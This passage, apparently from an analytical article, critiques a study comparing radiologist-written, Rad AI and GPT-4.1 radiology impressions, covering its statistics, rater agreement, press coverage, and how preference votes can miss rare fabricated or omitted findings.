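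The raters' comments fit this explanation. They left comments with 150 of their 680 ratings, and a single researcher sorted the comments by theme. Half were about the level of detail, 24% about clarity or priorities, 12% about recommendations and clinical inference, and 14% about other things. Factual accuracy was not a named theme, although the "other" group may include some remarks on it.

The clearest difference between the radiologists' impressions and Rad AI's is in completeness. The radiologists rated their own impressions more complete (p = 0.0016), meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 1.6 times in 1,000. They also found Rad AI's impressions slightly more concise (p = 0.03).

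The independent radiologists rated the impressions from Rad AI's model as more harmful than the radiologists' impressions, with scores for extent of harm of 1.21 and 1.12 (p = 0.028). Phadke and colleagues write that neither group of radiologists showed a significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions, but the p-value in their own table is below their significance threshold of 0.05. The result is still weak evidence of a real difference, because the paper contains 42 comparisons of scores, and about two of them should fall below 0.05 by chance even if all the sources were equally good.

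An average harm score of 1.21 out of 3 makes it easy to overlook the few impressions that received the highest score, which are the ones a hospital would most want to read. On a three-point scale, the average and standard deviation together largely determine how often raters gave each score. If all 240 ratings were complete, the independent radiologists gave the highest score for extent of harm to four or five of Rad AI's impressions, about four of GPT-4.1's and about two of the radiologists'. The oncologists gave it to four or five of the radiologists' impressions, about as many of Rad AI's and one of GPT-4.1's. These counts are too small to rank the sources.

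Adding up scores for different qualities can hide even more. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study from a Dutch hospital, the physicians' summaries scored higher on completeness and the model's on conciseness. Both differences were significant, but they didn't show in the total score, which had a median of 14.0 out of 15 for each source.

### Whether a nine-point lead could be chance

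Phadke and colleagues report p = 0.07 for radiologists' preference for their own impressions over Rad AI's. They used a two-proportion z-test, which is meant for shares from two separate samples, such as the share of radiologists and the share of oncologists who chose Rad AI's impression. But both shares here come from the same 200 choices. Because a vote for one text can't go to the other, chance variation that raises one share tends to lower the other, so the gap between them varies more than it would with separate samples.

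Pollsters face the same problem with the lead of one candidate over another. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a poll with a margin of 3 points for each candidate's share, for which the margin on the lead is about 6. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, explain how to calculate it. Each vote for one candidate counts as 1, each vote for the rival as -1 and each vote for anyone else as 0. The average of these numbers is the lead, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

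$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n$ is the number of votes. For the original authors:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.525 + 0.435 - 0.09^2}{200}} \approx 0.069$$

If the shares came from separate samples of 200, the standard error would be 0.050, which gives exactly the published p-value of 0.0716. With a standard error of 0.069, the p-value rises to about 0.19.

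We can check this without the formula by setting aside the eight votes for GPT-4.1. The remaining 192 votes split 105 to 87, a lead of 18. In 192 tosses of a fair coin, heads or tails would lead by at least that much about one time in five.

The mistake does not seem self-serving, since it made the radiologists' lead over Rad AI's model look closer to significant than it was. It makes no practical difference to the results for GPT-4.1 among radiologists, because leads such as 105 to 8 are far too large to be due to chance. It does not affect the scores either, because Phadke and colleagues analyzed those with a test designed for paired ratings of the same report.

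The next table gives the radiologist's lead over Rad AI's model in each group, in percentage points. The 95% interval is the range of true leads reasonably compatible with the votes.

| Raters | Lead | 95% interval | Published p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 9.0 | -4.5 to 22.5 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Independent radiologists | -1.3 | -13.0 to 10.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Oncologists | -5.4 | -15.7 to 4.9 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

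### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

None of these leads is statistically significant, so the votes in every group are compatible with no real preference between the radiologist's text and Rad AI's. They are also compatible with a real preference in either direction. For the independent radiologists, the interval runs from a 13-point lead for Rad AI's model to a lead of about 10 points for the radiologist's text. A study of this size could easily produce these results even if radiologists in general would choose the human impression 48% of the time, Rad AI's 38% and GPT-4.1's 14%.

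Treating a non-significant result as proof of equality also makes equality easier to claim from a small study. With 24 choices instead of 240 and the same vote shares, the interval would run from about -38 to 36 percentage points. The lead would still be non-significant, but the interval would be too wide to rule out a large preference for either the model's or the radiologists' impressions.

To show that a model is not worse, researchers have to decide how much worse would still be acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. If they set it at 10 points, the whole 95% interval for the radiologist's lead has to lie below 10. The oncologists' votes would then pass, since their interval ends at 4.9. The independent radiologists' votes would narrowly fail at 10.5, and the original authors' would clearly fail at 22.5. With a margin of 15 points, the independent radiologists' votes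 would also pass, so researchers need to fix the margin before they see the data. The paper doesn't specify one. To claim equivalence, researchers would also have to rule out a lead for the model larger than the margin.

A narrower margin requires many more votes. Suppose there is truly no preference between the radiologist's text and Rad AI's, and GPT-4.1 gets about 14% of the votes, as it did from the independent radiologists. A study would then need about 680 votes for an 80% chance of passing a 10-point margin, and about 2,700 for a 5-point margin.

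A reasonable margin for a preference is also hard to choose. A hospital might accept a model that loses by 10 points because radiologists dislike its phrasing, but not one that loses by 3 points because it leaves out tumours. A margin for a particular kind of error would be easier to justify, but serious errors are rare, so studying them would require even larger samples.

Some researchers set a non-inferiority margin and then misread the test. In *Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o*, residents' medical records averaged 89.57 points and GPT-4o's averaged 88.94, with a margin of 5 points. The researchers took p > 0.05 as confirmation that GPT-4o was not inferior. But a non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the model is worse by at least the margin, and only a small p-value is evidence against that assumption. A large one would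 mean they had failed to show non-inferiority. If the p-value came from an ordinary test for a difference, it doesn't show whether the gap is within the margin. The true gap may well be under 5 points, but the researchers needed a confidence interval around the 0.63-point difference to show that.

### When 240 votes come from three people

The intervals above treat every vote as independent, but votes by the same person tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. A radiologist who likes short impressions will probably keep choosing them, so an 80th vote from that radiologist adds less information than a first vote from someone new.

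Phadke and colleagues don't report how each rater voted. Together, the independent radiologists gave Rad AI's model three more votes than the radiologists' impressions. Each of the three might have favoured the model by one vote, or one might have favoured the human text by 12, another split evenly and the third favoured the model by 15. These invented patterns give the same total, but the second would mean that radiologists differ sharply. If we treated the three raters in the second pattern as a sample of all radiologists, the 95% interval for the average lead would run from about -43 to 41 points, because three raters give very little evidence of how much others might vary.

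Results for each rater can also make a conclusion more convincing. Van Veen and colleagues published the average score that each of their five radiologists gave GPT-4 relative to the human impressions. Calculated from those five averages alone, the 95% interval for the average preference for GPT-4 is about 0.8 to 4.8 on completeness and 0.3 to 3.0 on correctness. Both intervals are above zero, so the result doesn't depend on treating the 500 comparisons as independent opinions.

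Researchers can also account for clustering with a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between raters as well as between sources. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three chest radiologists judge whole reports written by several models and by radiologists for 478 patients. Each source received 1,434 ratings, and the analysis gave each rater and each case its own baseline.

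In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) divided the rating among more people. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared one-sentence patient summaries by GPT-4o and by physicians for 99 visits, with one rater per visit. The raters' baselines had a standard deviation of about 0.65 to 0.80 on a five-point scale, about as large as GPT-4o's 0.78-point lead on accuracy. GPT-4o also scored significantly higher on completeness and usefulness. The vote was less decisive, with 50 for GPT-4o, 38 for the physicians and 11 ties. Without the ties, GPT-4o won 56.8% of the time, with an interval from 46.4% to 66.7%, so an even split remains possible. The votes alone would have supported a much more cautious conclusion than the scores.

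Giving each rater a baseline accounts for strictness, which affects all sources alike, but not for a rater's particular liking for the model's style. To account for that, the analysis also has to let the difference between sources vary by rater, and estimating this variation well takes more than three raters. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that their low p-values may reflect a few people's preferences, and that a larger study might find differences theirs missed.

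### How far the raters agreed

Phadke and colleagues used the 40 reports that two members of a group had rated to measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For a choice between sources, two answers either match or don't. For scores, the size of the gap can count as well, and *krippendorffsalpha*, a software package for calculating the statistic, includes a version based on squared differences. Phadke and colleagues regard values above 0.8 as strong and values below 0.67 as poor.

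| Question | Independent radiologists | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.67 | not asked |
| Completeness | 0.30 | not asked |
| Correctness | 0.03 | not asked |
| Clarity | not asked | 0.05 |
| Clinical utility | not asked | -0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Extent of harm | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Preferred impression | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Nearly uniform scores can produce an alpha as low as the 0.03 for correctness. Suppose two raters check 100 impressions and each marks 10 as faulty. If none of their choices overlap, they disagree on 20 impressions and agree on the other 80. Chance alone would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is 1 - 20/18, or about -0.11. If each had marked 50 as faulty and they still agreed on 80, alpha would be about 0.6.

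This happens in real studies too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, raters gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic, was -0.11. Changing a single rating can also have a large effect. In a *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) example with six items and three ratings each, it lowers alpha from 0.70 to 0.24.

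The correctness scores in Phadke and colleagues' study are lopsided in the same way. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about 87% of the independent radiologists' scores were 3, the highest possible. Two people scoring at random with those frequencies would match about 76% of the time. The radiologists could therefore have agreed that most impressions were correct and still produced the low alpha by disagreeing about which few contained errors.

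This bunching, known as a ceiling effect, also makes it hard to tell the sources apart. If most impressions get full marks, an excellent source can't score much higher than an adequate one. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help: the Dutch researchers used a five-point scale, and the median for correctness was 5.0 for both the model and the physicians.

Averages near the top of the scale can also hide differences in the lowest scores. GPT-4.1's impressions had the highest average correctness score from the independent radiologists, but they also received the lowest possible score six or seven times, compared with four times for the radiologists' impressions. These counts are again small, but they show why an average of 2.88 can't replace a count of bad errors.

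The ceiling can't explain the alpha of 0.03 for preference, because the votes were well spread between the radiologist's text and Rad AI's. Given how often the independent radiologists chose each source, two of them would pick the same favourite by chance in about 39% of cases. An alpha of 0.03 corresponds to agreement in about 41%, so one radiologist's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

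Alpha may have been close to zero because the raters had different tastes, or because the radiologist's text and Rad AI's were equally good and the raters chose between them more or less at random. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some cases to the same raters again a few weeks later. Raters with consistent tastes would repeat their choices more often than raters who saw no difference.

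The oncologists agreed on their favourites more often than the radiologists did, in about 53% of cases against 33% expected by chance, although as a group they had no clear preference. The best source may therefore have depended on the report, with a long impression more useful for some patients and a short one for others. This is only a possibility, because the 95% interval for the oncologists' alpha (0.05 to 0.50) overlaps with the radiologists'.

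Nearly all the agreement behind the 0.67 for conciseness may come from noticing which text was much longer. The researchers appear to have calculated alpha for all three sources together, since they give only one figure. If two radiologists agreed only that GPT-4.1's impressions were less concise than the others, and otherwise scored at random, the published averages and standard deviations would give an alpha of about 0.65. The same calculation for completeness gives only about 0.06, well below the actual 0.30, so the radiologists did agree to some extent on which individual impressions were complete.

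Phadke and colleagues think the low agreement probably reflects legitimate differences in clinical judgment, communication preferences and emphasis rather than measurement error. They argue that looking for a single ideal impression may hide these differences, and that models should adapt to their users.

There is good evidence that radiologists can write differently without disagreeing about the patient. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite chest X-ray reports in other styles, for example by shortening the list of normal findings. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the 480 rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. Radiologists often disagreed about how realistic a report sounded, and their ratings on a three-point scale were unanimous for only 59.1% of the reports.

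Legitimate differences explain disagreement about detail or emphasis better than disagreement about correctness. Whether the findings support the phrase "new since the prior CT" is not usually a matter of taste. If one radiologist gives an impression containing that phrase a 3 and another gives it a 1, either one of them missed the problem or they had different ideas of what the question covered. The lack of training before the study increases the chance that they understood the question differently.

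More detail about the ratings would help settle such questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the percentage of matching answers alongside alpha, because a lopsided distribution can make alpha misleading. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on academic writing, also compares the raters' average scores. On one question, one group gave scores about 0.3 points lower on average than the other, so part of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. Phadke and colleagues report neither the percentage of matching answers nor each rater's average.

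### From the paper to the press release

The paper concludes that AI impressions can be comparable to human ones in quality and safety, particularly after fine-tuning. Rad AI's 2026 press release, *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference*, uses firmer wording, describing the company's model as closely aligned with radiologists on completeness, correctness and conciseness. It doesn't mention that the radiologists who wrote the original impressions rated their own as more complete.

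The press release also states that general-purpose models "fall short in usability and clarity". Only the oncologists scored clarity, and they gave GPT-4.1 the highest average, 2.92 compared with 2.76 for Rad AI's model, a difference too large to attribute to chance if their ratings were independent. They rated all three sources almost the same for clinical utility. A fair summary would be that radiologists strongly preferred the shorter texts and oncologists did not.

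TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* reports that Rad AI's impressions were "similar" to the radiologists' in completeness, correctness and conciseness. It also reports the view of Andrew Del Gaizo, a coauthor who works for both Rad AI and Moffitt Cancer Center, that general-purpose models create more editing work and can invent content. The study didn't measure editing, and its radiologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions about as correct as those from Rad AI's model, though both of his claims may be true of other models or in daily use.

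## Invented and missing content that a preference can pass over

Counting votes correctly doesn't help with errors that the raters never noticed. Suppose a radiologist has to choose between the two impressions in the invented chest CT case. Impression A omits two of the four findings. Impression B includes all four but adds that the lung nodule is "new since the prior CT".

### Why a rater may choose Impression B

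The radiologist probably begins by checking both texts against the findings. B covers everything. A leaves out the adrenal nodule, which may need another test, and the absence of pulmonary embolism, which answers the clinician's question. Although that second result is normal, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) put its omission from a report on this kind of scan in the most urgent category of *RadMatch*, their method for comparing radiology reports finding by finding. B also reads well because it opens with the answer to the clinician's question.

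Then the radiologist looks for false statements. The invented phrase is easy to miss because it follows an accurate description of the size and lobe. A radiologist who notices it can see that the findings mention no earlier scan. But radiologists often add comparisons from the images, and a blinded rater doesn't know whether this writer had access to them. Only the earlier scan could show that the phrase is false, and without it many raters would assume the phrase is true.

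So B wins, which is defensible because A's two omissions may well be worse than B's five unsupported words, but the tally records only the win. A nodule that has appeared since the last scan worries clinicians more than one that has stayed the same size for years, so the phrase could lead to a biopsy the patient doesn't need. The opposite mistake, calling a nodule "unchanged" when it has grown, could delay a cancer diagnosis. A rater who likes short impressions might choose A instead, and then the tally would not show that A left out the adrenal nodule.

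Models do write such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the sentence "no significant interval change" in 34% of the older model's impressions, regardless of the findings, and in 17% of the radiologists'. It was the model's whole impression for one report whose findings described increasing fluid in the lungs. The study's new training method lowered the share to 24%. Those models were tiny by current standards, but *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, a 2025 review, still lists comparisons with non-existent earlier reports among the known faults of language models. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found them in 8 of 22 reports (36%) that a model wrote from images, but this figure is rough because the check was exploratory and had no blinded raters.

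### Types of error and what the findings reveal

Researchers usually sort errors into types before counting them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), for example, separates false findings, such as a small effusion added to a report of clear lungs, from omissions of important changes since the last scan. The table lists the types that matter most in an impression. Its examples all refer to the findings in the invented case, except the lost comparison.

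| Type of error | Example in an impression | Can a rater detect it from the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest" | Yes, as unsupported |
| Omission | No mention of the adrenal nodule | Yes, if the findings include it |
| Wrong side or location | "Small right pleural effusion" | Yes |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion" | Yes |
| Invented comparison | "New since the prior CT" | Only as unsupported; it may be true |
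| Lost comparison | "9 mm nodule", when the findings say it has grown from 6 mm | Yes, if the findings record the change |
| Dropped negation | "Pulmonary embolism" | Yes |

A wrong side, a wrong severity or a dropped negation in the impression contradicts a particular sentence in the findings, so a rater who compares the two will see the conflict. To catch an omission, the rater has to check the impression for each item in the findings. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise says that clinicians can find omissions only by recognizing that something is absent.

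An easily detected error can still do a lot of harm if nobody checks for it. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray reports, points out that reporting a collapsed lung or an effusion on the wrong side can lead to a procedure on the wrong side of the chest. A lost negation can be subtler than the one in the table. In one of the 2019 examples, the findings said that disease in the right lung was "no longer evident", but the older model wrote that it could be pneumonia.

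The rules for counting errors also affect the totals. If an impression puts a left effusion on the right, one researcher might count a single error of side, and another might count an omission and a fabrication. Corbière and colleagues count this as one error. Fabrication rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare, even when the texts are similar.

### Experiments with planted errors

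To measure how many errors physicians notice, researchers can plant known errors in reports and ask readers to find them. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes such an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in Cologne. They put 150 errors, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, into 100 of 200 reports. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, while two attending physicians and two residents averaged 80.0%. The best reader found 94.7%, missing 8 of the 150.

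Detection was much worse for some errors in head CT reports. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated factual errors from errors of interpretation. Individual human readers found 33% to 69% of the factual errors, despite spending 82 to 121 seconds on each report. In comments quoted in Health Imaging's *GPT-4 can proofread radiology reports for a penny apiece*, the researchers explain that a factual error often comes from changing a few characters and leaves the surrounding sentences coherent. The phrase "new since the prior CT" also leaves the sentence coherent, so little in the wording would make a reader stop.

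Planted errors may differ from those physicians make. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* used real errors. The researchers mixed 100 reports containing 120 errors with 100 error-free reports and gave them to eight readers. The table shows the share of errors found, averaged here across the four radiologists and the two readers who were physicians or other professionals outside radiology.

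| Type of error | Errors | Radiologists | Range among radiologists | Non-radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 32 | 73% | 56% to 88% | 63% |
| Addition | 19 | 78% | 53% to 89% | 55% |
| Wrong location | 29 | 91% | 79% to 97% | 88% |
| All types | 120 | 79% | 76% to 82% | 66% |

Radiologists found wrong locations more often than omissions, as expected if contradictions are easier to see than gaps. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 30 errors of each type. Junior radiologists did about as well as senior ones. The rates somewhat overstate how well radiologists detect errors, because the researchers excluded errors that a reader could verify only by looking at the images again.

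Corbière and colleagues made the task easier by giving radiologists a correct report to compare with each altered one. A language model wrote three versions of each of 100 CT reports and planted up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists read every version and, on average, logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted. The true detection rate may be lower, because some logged errors may have been differences that nobody planted. The radiologists judged only 29% of the logged errors clinically significant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. A rater can therefore notice an error and still give it little weight.

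Everyone in these experiments knew that their job was to find errors, and in the Cologne and Wenzhou experiments half of the reports contained at least one. Raters in a preference study also have to judge style, completeness and length, usually for two or three texts at once, and may read dozens of reports without meeting a serious error, so they probably catch a smaller share of errors. No experiment here measured that share directly, but assuming that they catch half is not especially pessimistic, because half is in the middle of the range that Kim and colleagues found for factual errors.

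### How often models invent or omit content

Recently measured fabrication rates range from below 1% to more than half of texts, mostly because the tasks and models differ. Fabrication can be rare when a task requires little rewriting. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model moved the content of existing reports into templates. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Among the 100 reports that matched their sources least well, the main fault was missing content in 63 and fabrication in 4.

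Summarizing gives a model more room for error. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) tested small models, such as Mistral-7B, on reports of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. It found fabrications at rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of these gave the wrong side for the vessel, an error that a rater with the source report could detect. The task is close to writing an impression, but a current commercial model might do far better than these small ones.

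Models that write whole reports from images also have to interpret the scan, so their error rates are weak evidence about summarizing. The rates do show how much models can differ on the same task. In the study by Lim and colleagues, fabrications appeared in 5.4% to 17.4% of the chest X-ray reports from four models, but in 0.3% of those from a fifth, AIRead. In the small exploratory check of 22 reports, 13 contained incorrect or unsupported content and 15 missed a major finding.

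Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what the text should have included. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed ten possible omissions from each of 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. They agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. But of the 141 omissions that at least one clinician considered meaningful, only 71 were considered meaningful by both. Any summary of hospital records as long as these has to leave out a great deal, so the result doesn't show how often models omit something important from a radiology impression.

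None of these studies measured how often a current model fabricates or omits content when it drafts an impression from a radiologist's findings. The closest evidence is the Stanford rates, which come from GPT-4 and pool radiology with other medical texts. In *From Radiology Findings to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Powered Impressions* (2025), Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues had two radiology fellows rate impressions by five models for potential harm, but the abstract ranks the models and gives no fabrication rate.

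### What a sample of 100 or 200 reports can miss

Even a careful count tells us little about rare errors if the sample is small. If a proportion $p$ of a model's impressions contain a serious error, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 3% of reports contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in 100 reports is $0.97^{100}$, or about 0.05. A study that finds no serious error in 100 reports therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% range for the true rate at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an event.

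That calculation assumes raters notice every error. If they notice only a share $d$ of errors, the probability of finding none becomes $(1-dp)^n$, and the upper limit rises to about $3/(dn)$. The table gives the exact limits when raters find no serious errors.

| Reports in the sample | Highest plausible rate if raters catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
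| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

These are typical sample sizes. Ziegelmayer and colleagues used 25 cases, Tasneem and colleagues 100 and Phadke and colleagues 200.

Now suppose that a model makes a serious error in 1 of every 200 impressions. A sample of 200 will contain no such error with probability

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

If raters catch half of the errors, the probability that nobody notices one is

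$$0.9975^{200} \approx 0.61$$

So a study the size of the one by Phadke and colleagues would more often than not report no serious errors. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one, researchers would need about 600 reports if raters catch every serious error, and about 1,200 if they catch half.

A rate of 1 in 200 is plausible for radiologists too. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) cites estimates that up to 15% to 20% of reports contain errors and that 3% to 5% of those errors could cause harm. Multiplying the two gives roughly one potentially harmful error per 100 to 220 reports. These estimates may not hold at every hospital, but they suggest that potentially harmful errors are rare enough for a typical preference study to miss.

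Adding raters helps less than it seems to because they can miss the same errors. If three raters each caught half of the errors independently, together they would miss only one in eight. But if one rater can't check an invented comparison, the other two can't either. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgments of harm may underestimate "rare but consequential failure modes", and describe their low harm scores as reassuring but not definitive.

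### How a model can win more votes and make more serious errors

A vote for better phrasing counts as much as a vote against an impression that misses a tumour. Nearly every pair differs in phrasing, length and detail, but very few contain serious errors, so the win rate mostly reflects phrasing, length and detail.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, each has one impression by a model and one by a radiologist. The model makes a serious error in 30 reports and the radiologist in 10, never in the same report. Raters notice half of these errors and always vote against an impression when they notice one. When they notice none, they prefer the model's text 55% of the time, perhaps because it is more complete.

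| Serious error in | Reports | Votes for the model | Votes for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither impression | 960 | 528 | 432 |
| The model's impression only | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| The radiologist's impression only | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 | 456 |

The model wins 54.4% of the votes and makes three times as many serious errors as the radiologist. Better raters would barely change this result. If they noticed every error, the model would get 528 votes from the reports without errors and 10 from those where only the radiologist made one, or 53.8%. If it made as few serious errors as the radiologist, it would get 54.9%. Tripling serious errors therefore lowers the model's share by about one percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in a study with a few hundred votes.

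The example is invented, but real ratings of clarity and fabrication have diverged in the same way. In the study by Lim and colleagues, raters found the language clear in 78.1% of the radiologists' chest X-ray reports, 88.0% of those by the model Lingshu and 88.4% of those by MedVersa. They found fabrications in 0.1%, 11.0% and 12.3%, respectively. Clarity ratings alone would have placed the two models above the radiologists.

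Preference votes can also mislead in the other direction. A model that makes fewer serious errors than radiologists could lose most votes because its impressions are too long.

### Radiologists make errors too

Defenders of these models can fairly reply that hospitals already rely on imperfect impressions. If a radiologist would have made a serious error in 10 of 1,000 reports, then a model with 8 is an improvement, even though 8 sounds alarming on its own. What matters is the difference:

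$$\text{model's serious-error rate} - \text{radiologist's serious-error rate}$$

Plenty of evidence shows that the second rate is above zero. Radiologists made all 1,431 errors in the main Wenzhou test set during routine work, and the researchers classified 808 of them as clinically significant. Omissions outnumbered additions by three to one. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a search of 55,339 chest X-ray reports in which two models agreed on 606 suspected errors. Two radiologists checked 200 of these and agreed that 99 were real. If the same share of the rest were real, about 1 report in 180 would contain an error that the models could find from the text, and probably more would contain errors they couldn't.

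Errors that can only be found by looking at the image seem to be much more common. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reread chest X-rays from a public collection. When at least one of them thought the heart was enlarged, the original report didn't mention it in 43.8% of cases. That figure overstates the number of mistakes, because one radiologist's "probably" was enough for a case to count, and the original radiologist may have disagreed or considered the enlargement unimportant.

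Evidence comparing the errors of models and radiologists comes mainly from models that write whole reports from images. In the large chest X-ray study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, the model did slightly worse than the radiologists. Raters identified false-positive findings in 11.3% of evaluations of the model's reports and 9.7% of those of the radiologists' reports. For missed findings, the figures were 18.5% and 17.8%. In the study by Lim and colleagues, by contrast, raters had a clinically significant disagreement with 5.6% of AIRead's reports and 13.3% of those by residents. Either side can therefore do better, depending on the model and on whether it is compared with residents or experienced radiologists.

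Reports with the same number of errors can carry different risks. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, had radiologists compare model and human chest X-ray reports, then separately correct individual reports and mark which errors were clinically significant. Apart from errors about the findings themselves, the model's reports more often gave the wrong location, and the human reports more often gave the wrong severity. The preferences alone would not have revealed this difference. If a hospital replaced wrong severities with an equal number of wrong locations, its error total would stay the same, but different patients would be at risk.

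In practice, a radiologist would also review the model's draft, so the errors that remain after editing matter more than those in the draft. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) measured the remaining errors using simulated drafts of 20 chest CT reports. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of them. Three readers edited either a draft or a standard template for a normal scan, with the images available. An independent radiologist then found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in the reports that began as drafts and 0.38 in those that began as templates. These averages are about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining errors were planted ones that the readers had failed to correct.

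The direct evidence is weaker for impressions drafted from findings. The Stanford harm analysis slightly favoured GPT-4, but its percentages are difficult to interpret, and the study by Phadke and colleagues has too few ratings of serious harm to rank the sources. If radiologists make a serious error in 1 of 200 impressions and a model in 1 of 100, a study would need about 4,700 reports, each with both impressions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If raters caught only half of the errors, it would need about 9,400.

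## Hedged wording and advice for further tests

An impression can send a patient for an unnecessary scan even if it contains no false statements. If a model writes that a tumour "cannot be excluded" and advises an MRI, a rater can hardly refute the claim and may credit the text for thoroughness. Models can also make the opposite mistake and drop the word "possible", so that a suspicion in the findings becomes a diagnosis in the impression.

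### From "consistent with" to "cannot be excluded"

Radiologists hedge often, usually with good reason, since many findings have more than one possible cause. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, searched 276,778 chest X-ray reports for 35 expressions of uncertainty and found about one for every two reports, most often "likely", "may" or "appears". Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, collected 42 common hedging phrases from a smaller set of chest X-ray reports. The most common was "or", and "cannot be excluded" came fifth. The team used four language models to rank the phrases by certainty, with "most likely" at the top and "less likely" at the bottom. When six physicians judged 50 pairs of phrases, their choices matched the ranking 78% of the time on average, ranging from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for an internist.

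Surveys of how physicians understand these phrases seem to conflict. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) asked 74 radiologists and emergency physicians at one institution to match 18 phrases to probabilities. The two departments differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency physicians did. But in *Communication in radiology*, Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) found poor agreement when 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer center ranked ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The table gives the average rank of five terms, with the lowest and highest ranks in brackets.

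| Term | Radiologists | Referring physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.2 (1 to 10) | 9.2 (6 to 10) |
| Consistent | 9.0 (3 to 10) | 8.7 (4 to 10) |
| Possible | 6.9 (2 to 9) | 7.8 (5 to 9) |
| Indeterminate | 4.5 (1 to 10) | 4.9 (1 to 9) |
| Unlikely | 2.7 (1 to 8) | 2.9 (1 to 9) |

The group averages are close, which fits the result from Grant and colleagues. Individuals disagreed much more, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35. Some extreme ranks are probably mistakes, since a radiologist who put "compatible" at 1 may have read the scale backwards. Still, a report usually goes from one radiologist to one physician, so average agreement between the two professions doesn't help the patient much.

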